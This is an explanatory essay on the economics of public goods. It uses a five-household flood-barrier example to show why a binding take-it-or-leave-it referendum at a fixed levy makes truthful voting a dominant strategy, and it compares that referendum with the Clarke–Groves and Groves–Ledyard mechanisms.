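# How a take-it-or-leave-it referendum draws out true values for a public good

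## Why people hide what a public good is worth to them

A take-it-or-leave-it referendum puts a single proposal to a group of people. If it passes, the group gets a shared good and everyone pays a fixed sum, including the people who voted no. If it fails, nothing changes and nobody pays. Economists are interested in this kind of vote because, under the right conditions, no voter can gain by voting against their own opinion. Most other ways of choosing and paying for a shared good reward people for hiding what it is worth to them.

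Governments often need to know what a public good is worth to people. A baker can find out what bread is worth to customers by watching who buys it at what price, but flood protection isn't sold to individuals. In 1993 President Clinton signed an executive order that required US agencies to weigh benefits against costs for any regulation with an expected economic impact above $100 million a year. Rick Farrell, an official at the Environmental Protection Agency, told the workshop on which EPA's *Stated Preference* (2000) is based that surveys are the only way to estimate the benefits of many environmental goods. People answering these surveys may well think about what their answers will cost them.

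### When a public good is worth its cost

A pure public good is one that everyone enjoys once it exists, whose use by one person leaves no less for others, and from which nobody can exclude anyone else. National defence is the standard example. The second part of the definition comes from the American economist Paul Samuelson's 1954 paper *The Pure Theory of Public Expenditure*, which describes goods for which one person's consumption "leads to no subtractions from any other individual's consumption of that good". Richard Musgrave added the part about exclusion a few years later, according to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Public Goods*. Few real goods fully meet this definition. Stephen Enke complained in 1955 that highways, hospitals and libraries all get worse as more people use them. According to Hammond's *The Economist as Social Physician*, Samuelson agreed that the theory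 described an extreme case.

A flood barrier comes close to the extreme. Suppose a barrier for five households on a low street by a river would cost $500. (The sums are small to keep the arithmetic easy.) A household's willingness to pay, or value, is the most money it would give up to have the barrier. The values are $180 for household A, $150 for B, $110 for C, $60 for D and $20 for E, which add up to $520.

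The five households should build the barrier, because it is worth $520 to them in total and costs $500. No household would pay $500 alone, but all five would use the same barrier at the same time, so all five values count towards it. For a loaf of bread that one person eats, only that person's value counts. Samuelson's condition is based on this idea. For a one-off project, the condition is to provide the good when the sum of individual values covers its cost. For a good that comes in larger and smaller amounts, it is to keep adding units until the value of one more, summed over everybody, has fallen to the cost of that unit.

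The sum is the right test because it shows whether the bill can be split so that every household gains. Here the values exceed the cost by $20, so the street can charge each household $4 less than its value ($176, $146, $106, $56 and $16, a total of $500) and everyone ends up ahead. If the values had added up to less than $500, any way of splitting the bill would have charged at least one household more than the barrier was worth to it.

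The test is hard to apply because it requires five numbers, each known only to one household. Samuelson recognized this problem in his 1954 paper, which concludes, "The solution 'exists'; the problem is how to 'find' it."

### Paying less by claiming less

Free riding means enjoying a public good while leaving others to pay for it. In its simplest form, it involves no false statements. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy gives the example of Bob and Sally, who each value a radio station at 100 when the station costs 150. If they split the cost, each pays 75 and comes out 25 ahead. If Sally is willing to contribute, Bob gains 100 by letting her pay the full cost but only 25 by sharing it. If she isn't, he gains nothing by holding back and loses 50 by paying for the station himself. Holding back is better for Bob either way, so it is a dominant strategy, meaning a choice that does at least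 as well as any other whatever everyone else does. The same is true for Sally, so neither contributes and they don't get the station.

A government can stop this by making people pay, but it then has to decide how much to charge each person. The economist Silva points out that compulsory contributions would solve the problem only if the government knew people's preferences, which it doesn't. If it asks, people can free ride by answering dishonestly. Samuelson warned in 1954 that it is in each person's selfish interest to give "false signals", pretending to care less about a collective activity than they do.

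The flood barrier shows how this works. Suppose the street council asks every household for its value, builds if the reports add up to at least $500, and divides the $500 in proportion to the reports. The rule looks fair, since those who benefit more pay more. A's bill is

500 × (A's report) ÷ (sum of all five reports).

If everyone is truthful, A pays 500 × 180 ÷ 520, or about $173, and gains about $7. If A reports $160 while the others stay truthful, the reports add up to exactly $500, so the street still gets its barrier, but A pays only $160 and gains $20. Each of the others could gain by underreporting in the same way.

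| Household | Value | Payment if all are truthful | Lowest report that still gets the barrier, if the others are truthful |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | $180 | $173.08 | $160 |
| B | $150 | $144.23 | $130 |
| C | $110 | $105.77 | $90 |
| D | $60 | $57.69 | $40 |
| E | $20 | $19.23 | $0 |

Each household pays what it reports in the last column, so E could get its flood protection for nothing. But only one household can save the full $20. If A reports $160 and B reports $130, the total is $480 and the barrier isn't built, even though it was worth building and both households wanted it.

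Understating is a gamble because A doesn't know what the others will report, but a small understatement is a good gamble. Taking a dollar off its report can stop the barrier from being built only if the total would otherwise have been within a dollar of $500. In that case A would have paid almost its full $180 anyway, so it loses almost nothing. In every other case where the street builds the barrier, A pays less. If the others report truthfully, the first dollar off saves A about 63 cents.

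People have the same reason to hide their values when they trade private goods. The Nobel Prize's *Popular information* (2007) gives the example of a piano sale in which the seller and buyer each name a price and trade at the midpoint if the buyer's price is higher. The seller does better by naming a little more than the piano is worth to her, and the buyer by naming a little less. If each one's value is equally likely to fall anywhere between 0 and 1, then even under the best simple bidding rules they trade only when the buyer's value exceeds the seller's by at least 0.25, so they miss some sales that would have benefited both.

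As the group grows, the incentive to understate fades for private goods but not for public ones. One piano buyer among thousands has almost no influence on the price, so the buyer has little to gain by understating what the piano is worth. On a street with a thousand copies of the same five households and a thousand times the cost, A's first dollar of understatement saves it about 96 cents, and the chance that its report decides the outcome is tiny. A might as well report zero, and so might everyone else. *The Theory of Incentive Mechanisms and the Samuelson Critique* finds that the usual view, that decentralised arrangements work for private goods and fail for public ones, holds, but only with a large number of people and with procedures that don't depend on assumptions about what those people believe.

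Real people free ride less than this arithmetic implies. In a standard laboratory game, ten students get €10 each and choose how much to put into a common pot, which the experimenter doubles and shares out equally. If everyone puts in everything, each leaves with €20. If one student puts in nothing and the rest put in everything, that student leaves with €28. A purely selfish player would contribute nothing, yet contributions typically total 40% to 60% of the best possible amount. They shrink when the same people play repeatedly, though never to zero. *Free Riding and Collective Action* distinguishes the claim that public goods are undersupplied, held by Samuelson and Musgrave, from the claim that some are never supplied at all, which Mancur Olson seems to have held. The laboratory results fit the first claim. Underreporting is still a serious problem for anyone trying to apply Samuelson's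 condition, because a street whose residents report half their true values doesn't get a barrier.

### Claiming more than it is worth

Cutting the link between what people report and what they pay gives them a reason to overstate their values instead of understating them. Suppose the county offers to cover the whole $500 if the five reported values add up to at least that much. A report now affects whether the barrier goes up but not what anyone pays. Every household wants a free barrier, so each has an incentive to report an enormous value. Even E, which cares least, could get the barrier built by reporting $500. The county couldn't learn the true total from these reports, because they would add up to at least $500 even if the true values added up to only $50.

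Charging everyone the same fixed sum doesn't stop people misreporting if the council still adds up their reports. At $100 each, A, B and C want the barrier and should exaggerate its value to them. D would lose $40 and E would lose $80, so both should report zero, which is the most they can do to stop it. Richard Carson, Theodore Groves and Mark Machina derive this result in their EPA workshop paper. If people's bills are fixed and they think a larger total makes the project more likely, their best answer is a huge number when they value the project above the bill and zero when they value it below.

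Early surveys on environmental goods asked people to name the most they would pay and got a large number of zeros, where many economists had expected absurdly high figures. Later comparisons found that naming an amount produced lower values than answering yes or no to a stated price. Carson, Groves and Machina argue that sensible people would answer this way. The zeros come from people who expect the project to cost them more than it is worth to them. People with high values also have a reason to understate them, because being asked for your maximum is a fairly strong hint that your bill may depend on your answer.

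This explanation is plausible, but it relies on guesses about how respondents thought their answers would be used. It also implies that the same question can raise one person's answer and lower another's, so researchers can't correct the results by subtracting a fixed percentage.

### Strategy without lying

Samuelson considered training people to report honestly, but didn't expect the training to last. The alternative is to change the procedure. Leonid Hurwicz, who shared the 2007 economics prize for starting this line of research, described a mechanism as a game in which people send messages and a rule fixed in advance assigns an outcome to every set of messages. The designer can choose the rule but can't control the messages. On the street by the river, the messages are the values people report, and the outcome is whether the barrier is built and how much each of the five bills is.

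Hurwicz introduced the term "incentive compatibility" in 1972, according to the Nobel Prize account. A procedure is incentive-compatible if answering truthfully is each person's best strategy. Economists sometimes use the term in a weaker sense, in which truth is best if the others are truthful too. The stronger sense, which is the one that matters for referendums, is that truth is a dominant strategy, meaning it is best whatever the others do. The proportional rule fails this test. A's best report is $160 when the others report $340 between them, but $100 when they report $400. A therefore has to predict its neighbours' reports to choose well, and its true value is rarely the best report.

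Acting strategically means choosing the answer that serves you best. Under some procedures that is the true answer, so a calculating voter and an honest voter respond the same way. Carson, Groves and Machina think many economists mistakenly concluded from Samuelson's remark about false signals that people who act strategically are liars.

A procedure is incentive compatible if, in theory, it gives people a reason to be truthful. Whether they are truthful in practice is a separate question, and Poe and Vossler (2012) complain in *Consequentiality and contingent values* that researchers often confuse the two. Poe and Vossler use "demand revelation" to mean how closely actual choices match true values, which researchers can learn only by observation. A procedure can have either property without the other. For example, people may misread the rules of an incentive-compatible procedure, or care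 about something the theory leaves out, such as how their neighbours fare.

To test whether votes match people's true values, an experimenter has to know those values, and the easiest way is to assign them. Poe and Vossler pool four laboratory studies that did this. In one, a majority vote decided whether everybody in the room would pay $5 and receive the good, which was a sum of money that differed from person to person. People should vote yes if their assigned value is above $5 and no if it is below. Across the four studies, 556 of 603 votes (92.2%) matched the assigned values. Most of the votes that didn't match came from people whose value and cost were close, often within 50 cents. However, a group of university students in Northern Ireland noticeably departed from their assigned values even with $2 at stake, and Poe and Vossler have no explanation for this.

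The match is good but not perfect, even in about the easiest possible setting. The participants knew their values to the cent, and no household knows what a flood barrier is worth to it with that precision.

### One vote at $100

All of those laboratory studies used the remedy that economists propose for the street by the river, which is to replace stated amounts with a vote. The five households vote once, yes or no, on building the barrier at a levy of $100 per household. If a majority votes yes, every household must pay the levy, however it voted, and the five levies cover the $500. If a majority votes no, the status quo stands, with no barrier and no levy. A can't reduce the levy by understating its value, because the amount is fixed. It can't exaggerate either, because it can't give a stronger answer than yes. If every household votes by its true value, A, B and C vote yes, D and E vote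 no, and the barrier passes by three to two.

Carson and Groves (2011), in *Incentive and information properties of preference questions*, state that when people face one yes-or-no question about a pure public good, telling the truth is the dominant strategy under specific conditions. They add that these conditions are often difficult and sometimes impossible to meet, in markets and elections as much as in surveys. They also admit that each answer reveals very little. A's yes shows that the barrier is worth at least $100 to A, but A would give the same answer if it were worth $101 or $10,000.

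For that reason the vote doesn't refute Samuelson's 1955 claim that no decentralised market or voting procedure could work out the best level of a public good. Honest votes can still lead to a bad decision. If three households valued the barrier at $101 and the other two at nothing, it would pass by the same three to two, and the street would spend $500 on something worth $303.

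## Why voting truthfully is the best strategy

No household can do better for itself by voting dishonestly, although honest votes can still produce a bad decision for the street. Economists call a voter pivotal if that voter's vote changes the outcome. A false vote matters only when the voter is pivotal, and then it produces the outcome the voter likes less.

### One household's vote, case by case

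Household A values the barrier at $180, so it gains $80 if the barrier passes at a levy of $100. A doesn't know how its four neighbours will vote, but all that matters to A is how many of them vote yes. The barrier needs three yes votes out of five.

| Yes votes among the other four | If A votes yes | If A votes no | What a false no costs A |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 or 1 | Fails, A gains $0 | Fails, A gains $0 | Nothing |
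| 2 | Passes, A gains $80 | Fails, A gains $0 | $80 |
| 3 or 4 | Passes, A gains $80 | Passes, A gains $80 | Nothing |

The four neighbours can vote in 16 different ways, and in six of them exactly two say yes. A false no costs A $80 in those six cases and changes nothing in the other ten. Voting no never leaves A better off, so A doesn't have to predict its neighbours' choices, which it had to do under the proportional rule.

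The same table applies in reverse to D, which values the barrier at $60 and so loses $40 if it is built. If exactly two neighbours vote yes, a false yes from D gets the barrier built and costs D $40. Otherwise D's vote has no effect. B and C are in A's position, with $50 and $10 to gain, and E is in D's position, with $80 to lose.

In the truthful three-to-two vote, A, B and C are each pivotal because the group would reject the barrier if any one of them switched to no. D and E aren't pivotal because the barrier would still pass, four to one, if either switched to yes.

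Osborne (2025), in *Models in Political Economy*, gives the same argument for a group of any size, including groups that can tie. If a coin toss settles ties, one vote can turn a defeat into a tie or a tie into a win, and either change is worth half as much to the voter as turning a defeat into a win. Osborne also allows people to abstain. If voting takes no time or money, voting for the option you prefer is never worse than abstaining and is sometimes better. If it does, abstaining can be the best choice, but voting for the option you like less never is.

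### What happens to free riding

A would still like to free ride. If the other four households paid for the barrier, A would gain $180 instead of $80. When contributions are voluntary, A can try to get this outcome by keeping its money. It can't do that in the referendum, because the levy doesn't depend on how A votes. If A votes no and the barrier passes anyway, A still owes $100. If A's no vote defeats the barrier, A saves $100 but loses flood protection worth $180 to it.

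D can't free ride either. It would like a free barrier, which would be worth $60 to it, but a yes vote supports both the barrier and the levy. Each household must vote for both or neither, so its vote depends on whether the barrier is worth more to it than the levy, which is what the council wanted to know.

### The general proof

The economists Vossler, Doyon and Rondeau (2012), in *Truth in Consequentiality*, prove the result for any number of voters and for many decision rules besides majority voting. They treat a vote as something that may change the probability that the authority goes ahead with a project. Call that probability P. Let U₁ be the voter's utility (a number for how well off the voter is) with the project and the levy, and U₀ the voter's utility under the status quo. The voter's expected utility is the average of the two, weighted by their probabilities:

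P × U₁ + (1 − P) × U₀ = U₀ + P × (U₁ − U₀).

The vote can affect only P. Replacing a true vote with a false one therefore changes expected utility by

(P after the false vote − P after the true vote) × (U₁ − U₀).

If the voter prefers the project, U₁ − U₀ is positive and the false vote is a no. A no vote can't raise P, so the first bracket is zero or negative. If the voter prefers the status quo, U₁ − U₀ is negative and the false vote is a yes. A yes vote can't lower P, so the first bracket is zero or positive. In both cases the product is zero or negative, so a false vote never raises expected utility.

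Suppose each dollar counts as one unit of utility and every household thinks there is a 30% chance that its neighbours will split two and two. On average, a false no would then cost A $24 and C $3, while a false yes would cost D $12 and E $24. If the chance were 1%, the average cost would be 80 cents for A, 10 cents for C, 40 cents for D and 80 cents for E. However small the chance, a false vote would never bring any of them a gain.

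The proof works however the other people vote, so the voter's beliefs about them hardly matter. The voter may also be unsure how the authority will use the votes. According to Vossler and colleagues, voting truthfully is still best if every decision rule the voter considers possible meets their conditions and at least one gives the vote some influence.

The result doesn't seem to depend on expected utility, which is a strong assumption about how people deal with risk. *Consequentiality* (Carson, Groves and List, 2014) relaxes that assumption in its model of a single yes-or-no choice. Because there are only two possible outcomes, a voter only needs to prefer a higher chance of the better outcome to a lower one.

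### What each condition rules out

The proof relies on four conditions, which Vossler and colleagues take from earlier work by Carson and Groves:

1. Voters care about the outcome.
2. The authority can enforce payment.
3. People cast one yes-or-no vote on one project.
4. More yes votes never lower the chance that the project goes ahead.

Together, these conditions make truthful voting a dominant strategy. Vossler and colleagues add that the guarantee fails if any one of them is dropped, though they can't rule out that a different set would also work. When a condition is missing, particular voters have an incentive to misreport in a particular direction, but others may still vote truthfully.

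The first condition is that voters care about the outcome. Someone who doesn't care has no reason to prefer one answer to the other, and so may answer arbitrarily. This condition is usually easy to meet when taxes pay for the project because, as Carson, Groves and Machina point out in their EPA workshop paper, even people who have no interest in the good care about how much tax they pay.

Enforceable payment, which the literature calls coercive, removes the incentive to vote yes falsely. Suppose the council instead builds the barrier after a yes vote and then asks for voluntary contributions. D and E should vote yes and keep their money, hoping that the others will pay. A and B still vote yes truthfully, but the council learns little from their votes because everyone who would like a free barrier votes the same way. Surveys that ask about donations do tend to find more support than fundraisers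 later collect.

The one-project condition rules out votes that are about anything other than the project on the ballot. Part of this condition is that the authority would carry out that project and not a different one, a requirement that Vossler and colleagues think Carson and Groves left implicit. Suppose the council treats a yes vote as support for flood defences in general, and might respond by building a grander barrier with a levy of $200. B wants the $100 barrier but may now vote no to avoid the larger levy.

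Without the fourth condition, supporters could have a reason to vote no. A contrived example is a council that distrusts unanimity and rejects any proposal that all five households support. If A's four neighbours vote yes, A has to vote no to get its barrier. Ordinary majority and two-thirds rules don't have this problem.

*Probabilistic Influence and Supplemental Benefits* (Carson, Groves and colleagues, 2004), an early draft of the 2014 study, sets out the conditions a little differently. It assumes a binding vote and requires that payment be compulsory and that the vote not affect any other offer the voters might get. Vossler and colleagues' one-project condition is much like this last requirement.

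Independence removes the incentive to vote no falsely in the hope of a better deal. If the council is likely to return with a $70 levy after a defeat, C can gain $10 now or $40 later, so it may well vote no even though it would rather have the barrier at $100 than not at all. Some American school boards work under rules that create this situation.

According to Carson and colleagues, independence also rules out deals between voters. On the street, D loses $40 if the barrier passes and C gains $10, so D could pay C $20 to vote no. C would end up with $20 instead of $10, and D would lose $20 instead of $40. The barrier would fail three to two, even though it is worth more to the street than it costs.

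If no such payments change hands, a group of households can't all gain by misreporting together. To defeat a barrier that would have passed, at least one household that wants it has to vote no, and that household ends up worse off. Similarly, a group can only pass a barrier that would have failed if at least one household that doesn't want it votes yes, which leaves that household worse off.

### From a binding vote to a survey

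Most economists who work on this subject are interested in stated-preference surveys, which estimate values from what people say they would choose. Respondents know that their answers don't bind anyone. Carson and colleagues move from the binding referendum to the survey in four steps, and argue that telling the truth remains the best strategy at each one.

Suppose the vote is only advisory. The council keeps the final say, but builds the barrier with a probability of 70% if a majority approves and 10% if not. When A is pivotal, its vote now moves the probability by 60 percentage points instead of 100, so a false no still leaves A worse off, by an expected $48 instead of $80.

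The argument works for any majority threshold. It also works without one, as long as a higher share of yes votes never lowers the chance of going ahead. Real advisory votes may work this way. Norway's referendum on joining the European Union was technically advisory, and the EPA workshop paper reports that some observers expected the government to join only if the majority in favour was substantial.

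A simple version of this rule sets the chance of building the barrier equal to the share of yes votes. Each yes vote on the street then adds 20 percentage points to that chance, however the others vote. On average, a false no vote therefore costs A $16 and a false yes vote costs D $8. Vossler and colleagues used a lottery of this kind in their Quebec field experiment.

Voting truthfully is still the best strategy when the result only might influence the council. If there is a 20% chance that the council will consider the result, every expected cost falls to a fifth, so A's $16 becomes $3.20. A loss multiplied by a positive number is still a loss, so the theory predicts that people will vote the same way at 20% as at 100%. Carson and colleagues found support for this prediction in votes they held at a sports card show.

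Finally, a random sample can replace the whole population. For this step, Carson and colleagues rely on Green and Laffont's *Sampling Approach to the Free-Rider Problem* (1978). Suppose a council polls a random 501 of a district's 5,001 households and charges all 5,001 if a majority of the sample says yes. A sampled household faces the same choice as before, because it will get both the barrier and the levy or neither, so the formula for what it loses by voting falsely doesn't change.

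Green and Laffont had already studied sampling in *On the Revelation of Preferences for Public Goods* (1977), for a procedure that asks people to state exact values and pays them subsidies. They insist that the government must act on what the sample reports, even if it has other information, because otherwise truth would stop being the best strategy. With a yes-or-no vote, the government can weigh the result against anything else it knows, and voting truthfully remains the best strategy as long as more yes votes never count against the project.

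Sampling also makes each vote more likely to decide the result. If every other household is equally likely to vote either way, one vote is decisive about 1.1% of the time among 5,001 voters and about 3.6% of the time among 501. Both chances are much smaller if opinion is lopsided. Green and Laffont note the same advantage in their procedure, and add that people in a sample may have trouble finding each other to collude. The drawback is sampling error, since a wrong decision by 501 households also affects the other 4,500.

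A stronger incentive is useful because people don't always know what a public good is worth to them. In *Imperfect Personal Information and the Demand Revealing Process*, Green and Laffont consider people who can learn their own tastes more accurately only with effort. The proof that voters should choose the option they prefer doesn't show that they will bother to work out which one that is, and a voter with 10 cents at stake may not.

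Together, the four steps imply that an advisory survey of a random sample can give people the same reason to be truthful as a binding referendum. Carson, Groves and Machina stress that the incentive comes from being able to influence a government decision by saying yes or no, so calling the survey question a referendum isn't enough.

### When a vote has no influence

The argument fails when a vote has no chance of influencing the outcome. P is then the same whether the vote is true or false, so the first bracket in the formula is zero and the voter's expected utility doesn't depend on the answer. Economists call a question consequential if the respondent believes that the answer may affect an outcome they care about. The theory doesn't predict whether people will answer truthfully when a question isn't consequential.

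Economic theory doesn't predict that people with nothing to gain or lose will lie. Some survey researchers assume that such people will be honest. Carson, Groves and Machina reply that this may be true, but that the theory gives no reason to believe or disbelieve it.

Voters' incentive to be truthful depends on whether they believe their vote could affect the result. Vossler and colleagues describe a voter who is certain that the others already form a majority. That voter expects to have no influence and so has no incentive to be truthful, even if the belief is wrong. A voter who thinks a close result is very unlikely, but possible, still has an incentive to be truthful.

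In theory, voting truthfully is the best strategy whether a voter is certain to influence the outcome or has only a one-in-a-million chance of doing so. If the voter has no chance of influencing it, neither vote is better than the other. It would be surprising if real people drew such a sharp line between a tiny chance and none.

### Why there must be only two outcomes

Economists have long known that voting truthfully is the best strategy in some yes-or-no votes, and they usually credit Robin Farquharson's 1969 work on voting. The standard examples are binding referendums and two-candidate elections. The result usually doesn't hold when there is a third option.

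Suppose the street can choose between a permanent wall, a folding barrier and doing nothing, and the option with the most votes wins. C likes the folding barrier best and the wall least, because the wall would block its view. If the other four households split evenly between the wall and doing nothing, the folding barrier cannot win, so C should vote for doing nothing to stop the wall. If they split evenly between the wall and the folding barrier, C should vote for the folding barrier. C's best vote now depends on how its neighbours vote, so it has no dominant strategy. Carson and Groves use the same ranking of three options to show how a survey can understate support for someone's favourite.

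A better-designed voting rule wouldn't solve the problem. The philosopher Allan Gibbard (1973) and the economist Mark Satterthwaite (1975) independently proved the Gibbard–Satterthwaite theorem, which covers voting rules that don't use chance, can produce three or more outcomes and allow voters to have any preferences. Under every such rule, either one voter dictates the result or someone can sometimes gain by misreporting their preferences.

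The theorem has exceptions when preferences follow certain patterns. Suppose the street is choosing the height of the barrier, and each household has a favourite height and likes other heights less the further they are above or below it. The council can ask each household for its favourite and build the middle one. Osborne shows that truthful reporting is a dominant strategy under this rule. If the middle request is 1.5 metres, a household that wants 2 metres gains nothing by asking for 3, because the middle request would still be 1.5.

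The theorem is about the number of possible outcomes. Carson and colleagues summarise it, not quite accurately, as saying that only mechanisms with two response options can be incentive-compatible. Osborne's voters have three choices, because they can vote for either option or abstain, but only two options can win. When voting is free, voting truthfully is still a dominant strategy for them.

The distinction matters because a ballot with two options can have more than two possible outcomes. If payment is voluntary, a yes vote can lead to a barrier with or without a bill. If the council might later propose a lower levy, a no vote can lead to no barrier or a cheaper one. Compulsory payment and independence of offers reduce the possible outcomes to the two on the ballot. Carson, Groves and Machina make a related point when they call the theorem essentially negative. It rules out most questions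 with more than two options but doesn't show that any particular yes-or-no question gets truthful answers.

### A weak guarantee

Under majority rule, truthful voting is only weakly dominant, meaning it is never worse than a false vote and sometimes better. The two are equally good when the voter isn't pivotal, which allows some odd results. If all five households vote no, the street goes without a barrier that three of them wanted. Yet no household could have changed the outcome by switching its vote alone, so none made a mistake given what the others did.

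Game theorists call such a situation a Nash equilibrium, and Osborne shows that votes between two options have many of them. Equilibria in which someone votes against their own preference seem implausible to Osborne, because that person can't gain by doing so and might make the option they like less win. If voting is free and nobody uses a dominated vote, the only equilibrium left is the one in which everyone with a preference votes truthfully.

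The problem disappears under a rule where every yes vote raises the chance of passage. Vossler and colleagues show that voting truthfully is then strictly better than voting falsely for everyone who isn't indifferent, and that truthful voting is the only equilibrium. The lottery based on the share of yes votes is such a rule, though a council might find it hard to explain to the street's residents why a barrier with 80% support had lost.

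A truthful vote shows only whether a household's value is above or below the levy, so survey researchers learn more by asking randomly chosen groups about different levies. In a district made up of many copies of the five households, 80% of truthful respondents would say yes at $50, 60% at $100 and 20% at $160. These shares show how values are spread across the district, but not any one household's exact value. Carson and Groves warn that because each person gives only one yes or no, such surveys need large samples and a good deal of testing beforehand to choose the amounts.

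## Choosing between a vote and mechanisms that ask for exact values

In a yes-or-no vote, C's $10 gain from the barrier counts as much as E's $80 loss. A council that knew exact values could avoid the mistakes this causes. Since the 1970s, economists have had procedures in which people report exact values and aren't rewarded for understating them. The best known is the Clarke–Groves mechanism, under which anyone whose report changes the decision pays a tax. Under the Groves–Ledyard mechanism, people request amounts of the good and pay a penalty if their request differs from the average. In theory, both mechanisms lead to better decisions than a vote, but each has a drawback that a vote avoids.

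| | Majority vote at a fixed levy | Clarke–Groves | Groves–Ledyard |
|---|---|---|---|
| What each household reports | Yes or no | Its exact value | How much of the good to add or take away |
| Best report | The truth, whatever others report | The truth, whatever others report | Depends on what others report |
| Decision | Sometimes wrong | Right if everyone is truthful | Right in equilibrium |
| Money | Levies cover the cost | Taxes on top of the cost, which the group can't get back | Payments exactly cover the cost |

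### A tax on changing the decision

Edward Clarke published his version of the tax in 1971. Groves, later Carson's co-author, published a more general one in 1973. Plassmann and Tideman (2016) trace the idea to William Vickrey's work on auctions and summarize it as the principle that people should bear the marginal costs of their actions.

On the street by the river, the council would still charge every household $100 if it built the barrier. It would first ask each household for its net value, meaning its value minus the levy, and build if the net values added up to zero or more. If everyone is truthful, the total is $20 and the council builds. It then works out what it would have decided leaving out each household's report in turn. A household whose report changed the decision pays an extra tax equal to what the change cost the other four.

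| Household | Net value | Sum of the other four | Extra tax | Final gain or loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | +$80 | −$60 | $60 | +$20 |
| B | +$50 | −$30 | $30 | +$20 |
| C | +$10 | +$10 | $0 | +$10 |
| D | −$40 | +$60 | $0 | −$40 |
| E | −$80 | +$100 | $0 | −$80 |

A can't lower its tax by reporting less. If it reports $70, it still owes $60. If it reports $50, the total falls to −$10, the council doesn't build, and A gets nothing instead of $20. Exaggerating doesn't help D either. To stop the barrier, it would have to claim a loss of more than $60, and it would then owe a $60 tax to avoid a $40 loss.

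Let v be a household's true net value and S the sum of the other reports. If S is negative, the household ends up with v + S if the council builds the barrier and nothing if it doesn't. If S is positive, the household ends up with v if the council builds and −S if it doesn't. Either way, building changes the household's payoff by v + S, so the household wants the council to build exactly when v + S is positive. The council will do that if the household reports v, so reporting truthfully is a dominant strategy, as it is in the vote.

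The barrier is worth only $20 more than it costs, so if the $90 in tax goes to people outside the street, the five households end up $70 worse off than if nobody had suggested a barrier.

Returning the $90 to the households in equal shares of $18 would give C a reason to lie. If C reports a net value of zero instead of $10, the council still builds, but the taxes on A and B rise to $70 and $40. Each household's refund then rises to $22, so C gains $4.

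More sophisticated refunds have a deeper problem. A's refund can depend only on the other four reports, because otherwise A would have a reason to distort its own. Now suppose A's net value had been −$80, like E's. The council would have rejected the barrier, nobody would have been pivotal, and there would have been no tax to share out. Since the other four reports are the same in both cases, A's refund must be the same too, so it must be zero. The council can't fund a refund by charging the others extra, because they would do better to stay out of the process. Drexl and Kleiner prove in *Why Voting?* that the same holds for every procedure that makes truth a dominant strategy, treats everyone alike, never runs a deficit and doesn't make people worse off for taking part.

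One solution is to give the money to somebody whose report doesn't count. If the council leaves C out of the calculation, the other four net values add up to $10, so it still builds. A pays $70, B pays $40, and C can keep the $110 without affecting anyone's incentives. No money leaves the street, although C, which hardly cares about the barrier, gains more than anyone else. Leaving one person out can also produce a larger total gain than voting. In one of Drexl and Kleiner's examples, with four people whose net values are equally likely to fall anywhere between −3 and 3, it produces an average total gain of 1.22, compared with 1.13 for the best voting rule.

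In 1979, Claude d'Aspremont and Louis-André Gérard-Varet proposed another solution, charging each household for the expected effect of its report on the others instead of the actual effect. The council calculates the charge from the odds of the other households having various values. Because the charge doesn't depend on what those households report, the council can pay them the money without giving them a reason to misreport. But a household now does best by telling the truth only if the others are truthful and households believe the same odds as the council. This reliance on odds is hard to avoid. Hellwig (2021) proves in *Public-Good Provision with Macro Uncertainty about Preferences* that, with more than two people, no procedure that treats everyone alike can always reach the efficient decision, balance its budget and keep people truthful when the odds change.

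### How people respond to the tax

People find the tax harder to deal with than a vote. *Learning Dynamics for Mechanism Design* (Healy, 2005) reviews the laboratory tests. In the first well-controlled test, by Attiyeh, Franciosi and Isaac, only 10% of reports were truthful, and 13 of the 20 participants never reported their true value. Kawagoe and Mori gave participants a table of payoffs, which raised the share of truthful reports to 47%. By contrast, 92.2% of the votes that Poe and Vossler pooled matched the assigned values.

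That comparison is unfair to the tax. A participant who reports $70 instead of $80 counts as untruthful, but would have cast a truthful vote. False reports also often cost the participant nothing. Kawagoe and Mori argue that people have trouble discovering that the truth never pays less, because so many other reports pay just as much. Cason and colleagues found support for this in an experiment with pairs of participants. Both members reported truthfully in about half of the pairs when false reports could pay as much as the truth, and in 81% of pairs when any false report was costly.

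Still, people don't need to know their values as precisely to vote as they do under the tax. To vote, A only has to know that the barrier is worth more than $100. Under the tax, the council would reject the barrier if A put its value at $150 instead of $180.

### Paying to disagree with the average

In 1977, Groves and John Ledyard found a different way to balance the budget, by giving up the requirement that truth be a dominant strategy. Their mechanism is for goods that can be provided in varying amounts. Each person i sends a number xᵢ, the number of units they want to add to the total (or, if negative, take away). The group provides the sum of these requests, X.

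With n people and a cost of c per unit, person i pays

cX/n + (γ/2) × [ ((n − 1)/n) × (xᵢ − mᵢ)² − sᵢ² ].

Here mᵢ is the average of the other people's requests, and sᵢ² is their variance (the sum of their squared distances from mᵢ, divided by n − 2), which measures how much the others disagree. Person i pays an equal share of the cost, plus a penalty for departing from the others' average, minus a rebate based on the others' disagreement, which person i can't influence. The designer chooses γ, the strength of the penalty.

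To see why this leads to the right amount, consider what it costs person i to ask for slightly more. The price per unit is

c/n + γ(xᵢ − x̄),

where x̄ is the average of all n requests. In a Nash equilibrium nobody can gain by changing their own request, so this price must equal what one more unit is worth to person i. Now add up the prices over everyone. The distances from the average cancel out, which leaves c. So the values of one more unit, summed over everybody, equal its cost, which is Samuelson's condition.

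The budget also balances for any set of requests, in equilibrium or not. Summed over the whole group, the squared terms in the penalties and in the rebates each equal n/(n − 1) times the sum of the squared distances from x̄, so they cancel and leave cX. Ledyard and Groves (1980) later proved that the mechanism's equilibria exist, in *The Existence of Efficient and Incentive Compatible Equilibria with Public Goods*.

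In *The Groves-Ledyard mechanism*, Chen and Plott (1996) tested the mechanism on groups of five, with each unit of the good costing 5. The best amount was 5 units, at which one more unit was worth −1, 0, 1, 2 and 3 to the five participants. With γ set to 1, the equilibrium requests are also −1, 0, 1, 2 and 3. The formula then gives payments of about 6.67, 4.17, 3.33, 4.17 and 6.67, which add up to the cost of 25. The participant who dislikes the good pays as much as the one who likes it most, because their requests are equally far from the average and the penalty is the same in both directions. Chen and Plott acknowledge that taking part can leave people worse off.

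Participants also have trouble knowing what to request. In this game, the keenest participant's best whole-number request is 4 units if the others request none, 3 if they request 2 in total, and 2 if they request 4. A participant who doesn't know the others' preferences cannot work out the equilibrium. For this reason, *Voting and Lottery Drafts as Efficient Public Goods Mechanisms* (Ledyard and Palfrey, 1990) describes the use of Nash equilibrium in such settings as controversial. At best, people may reach the equilibrium through practice.

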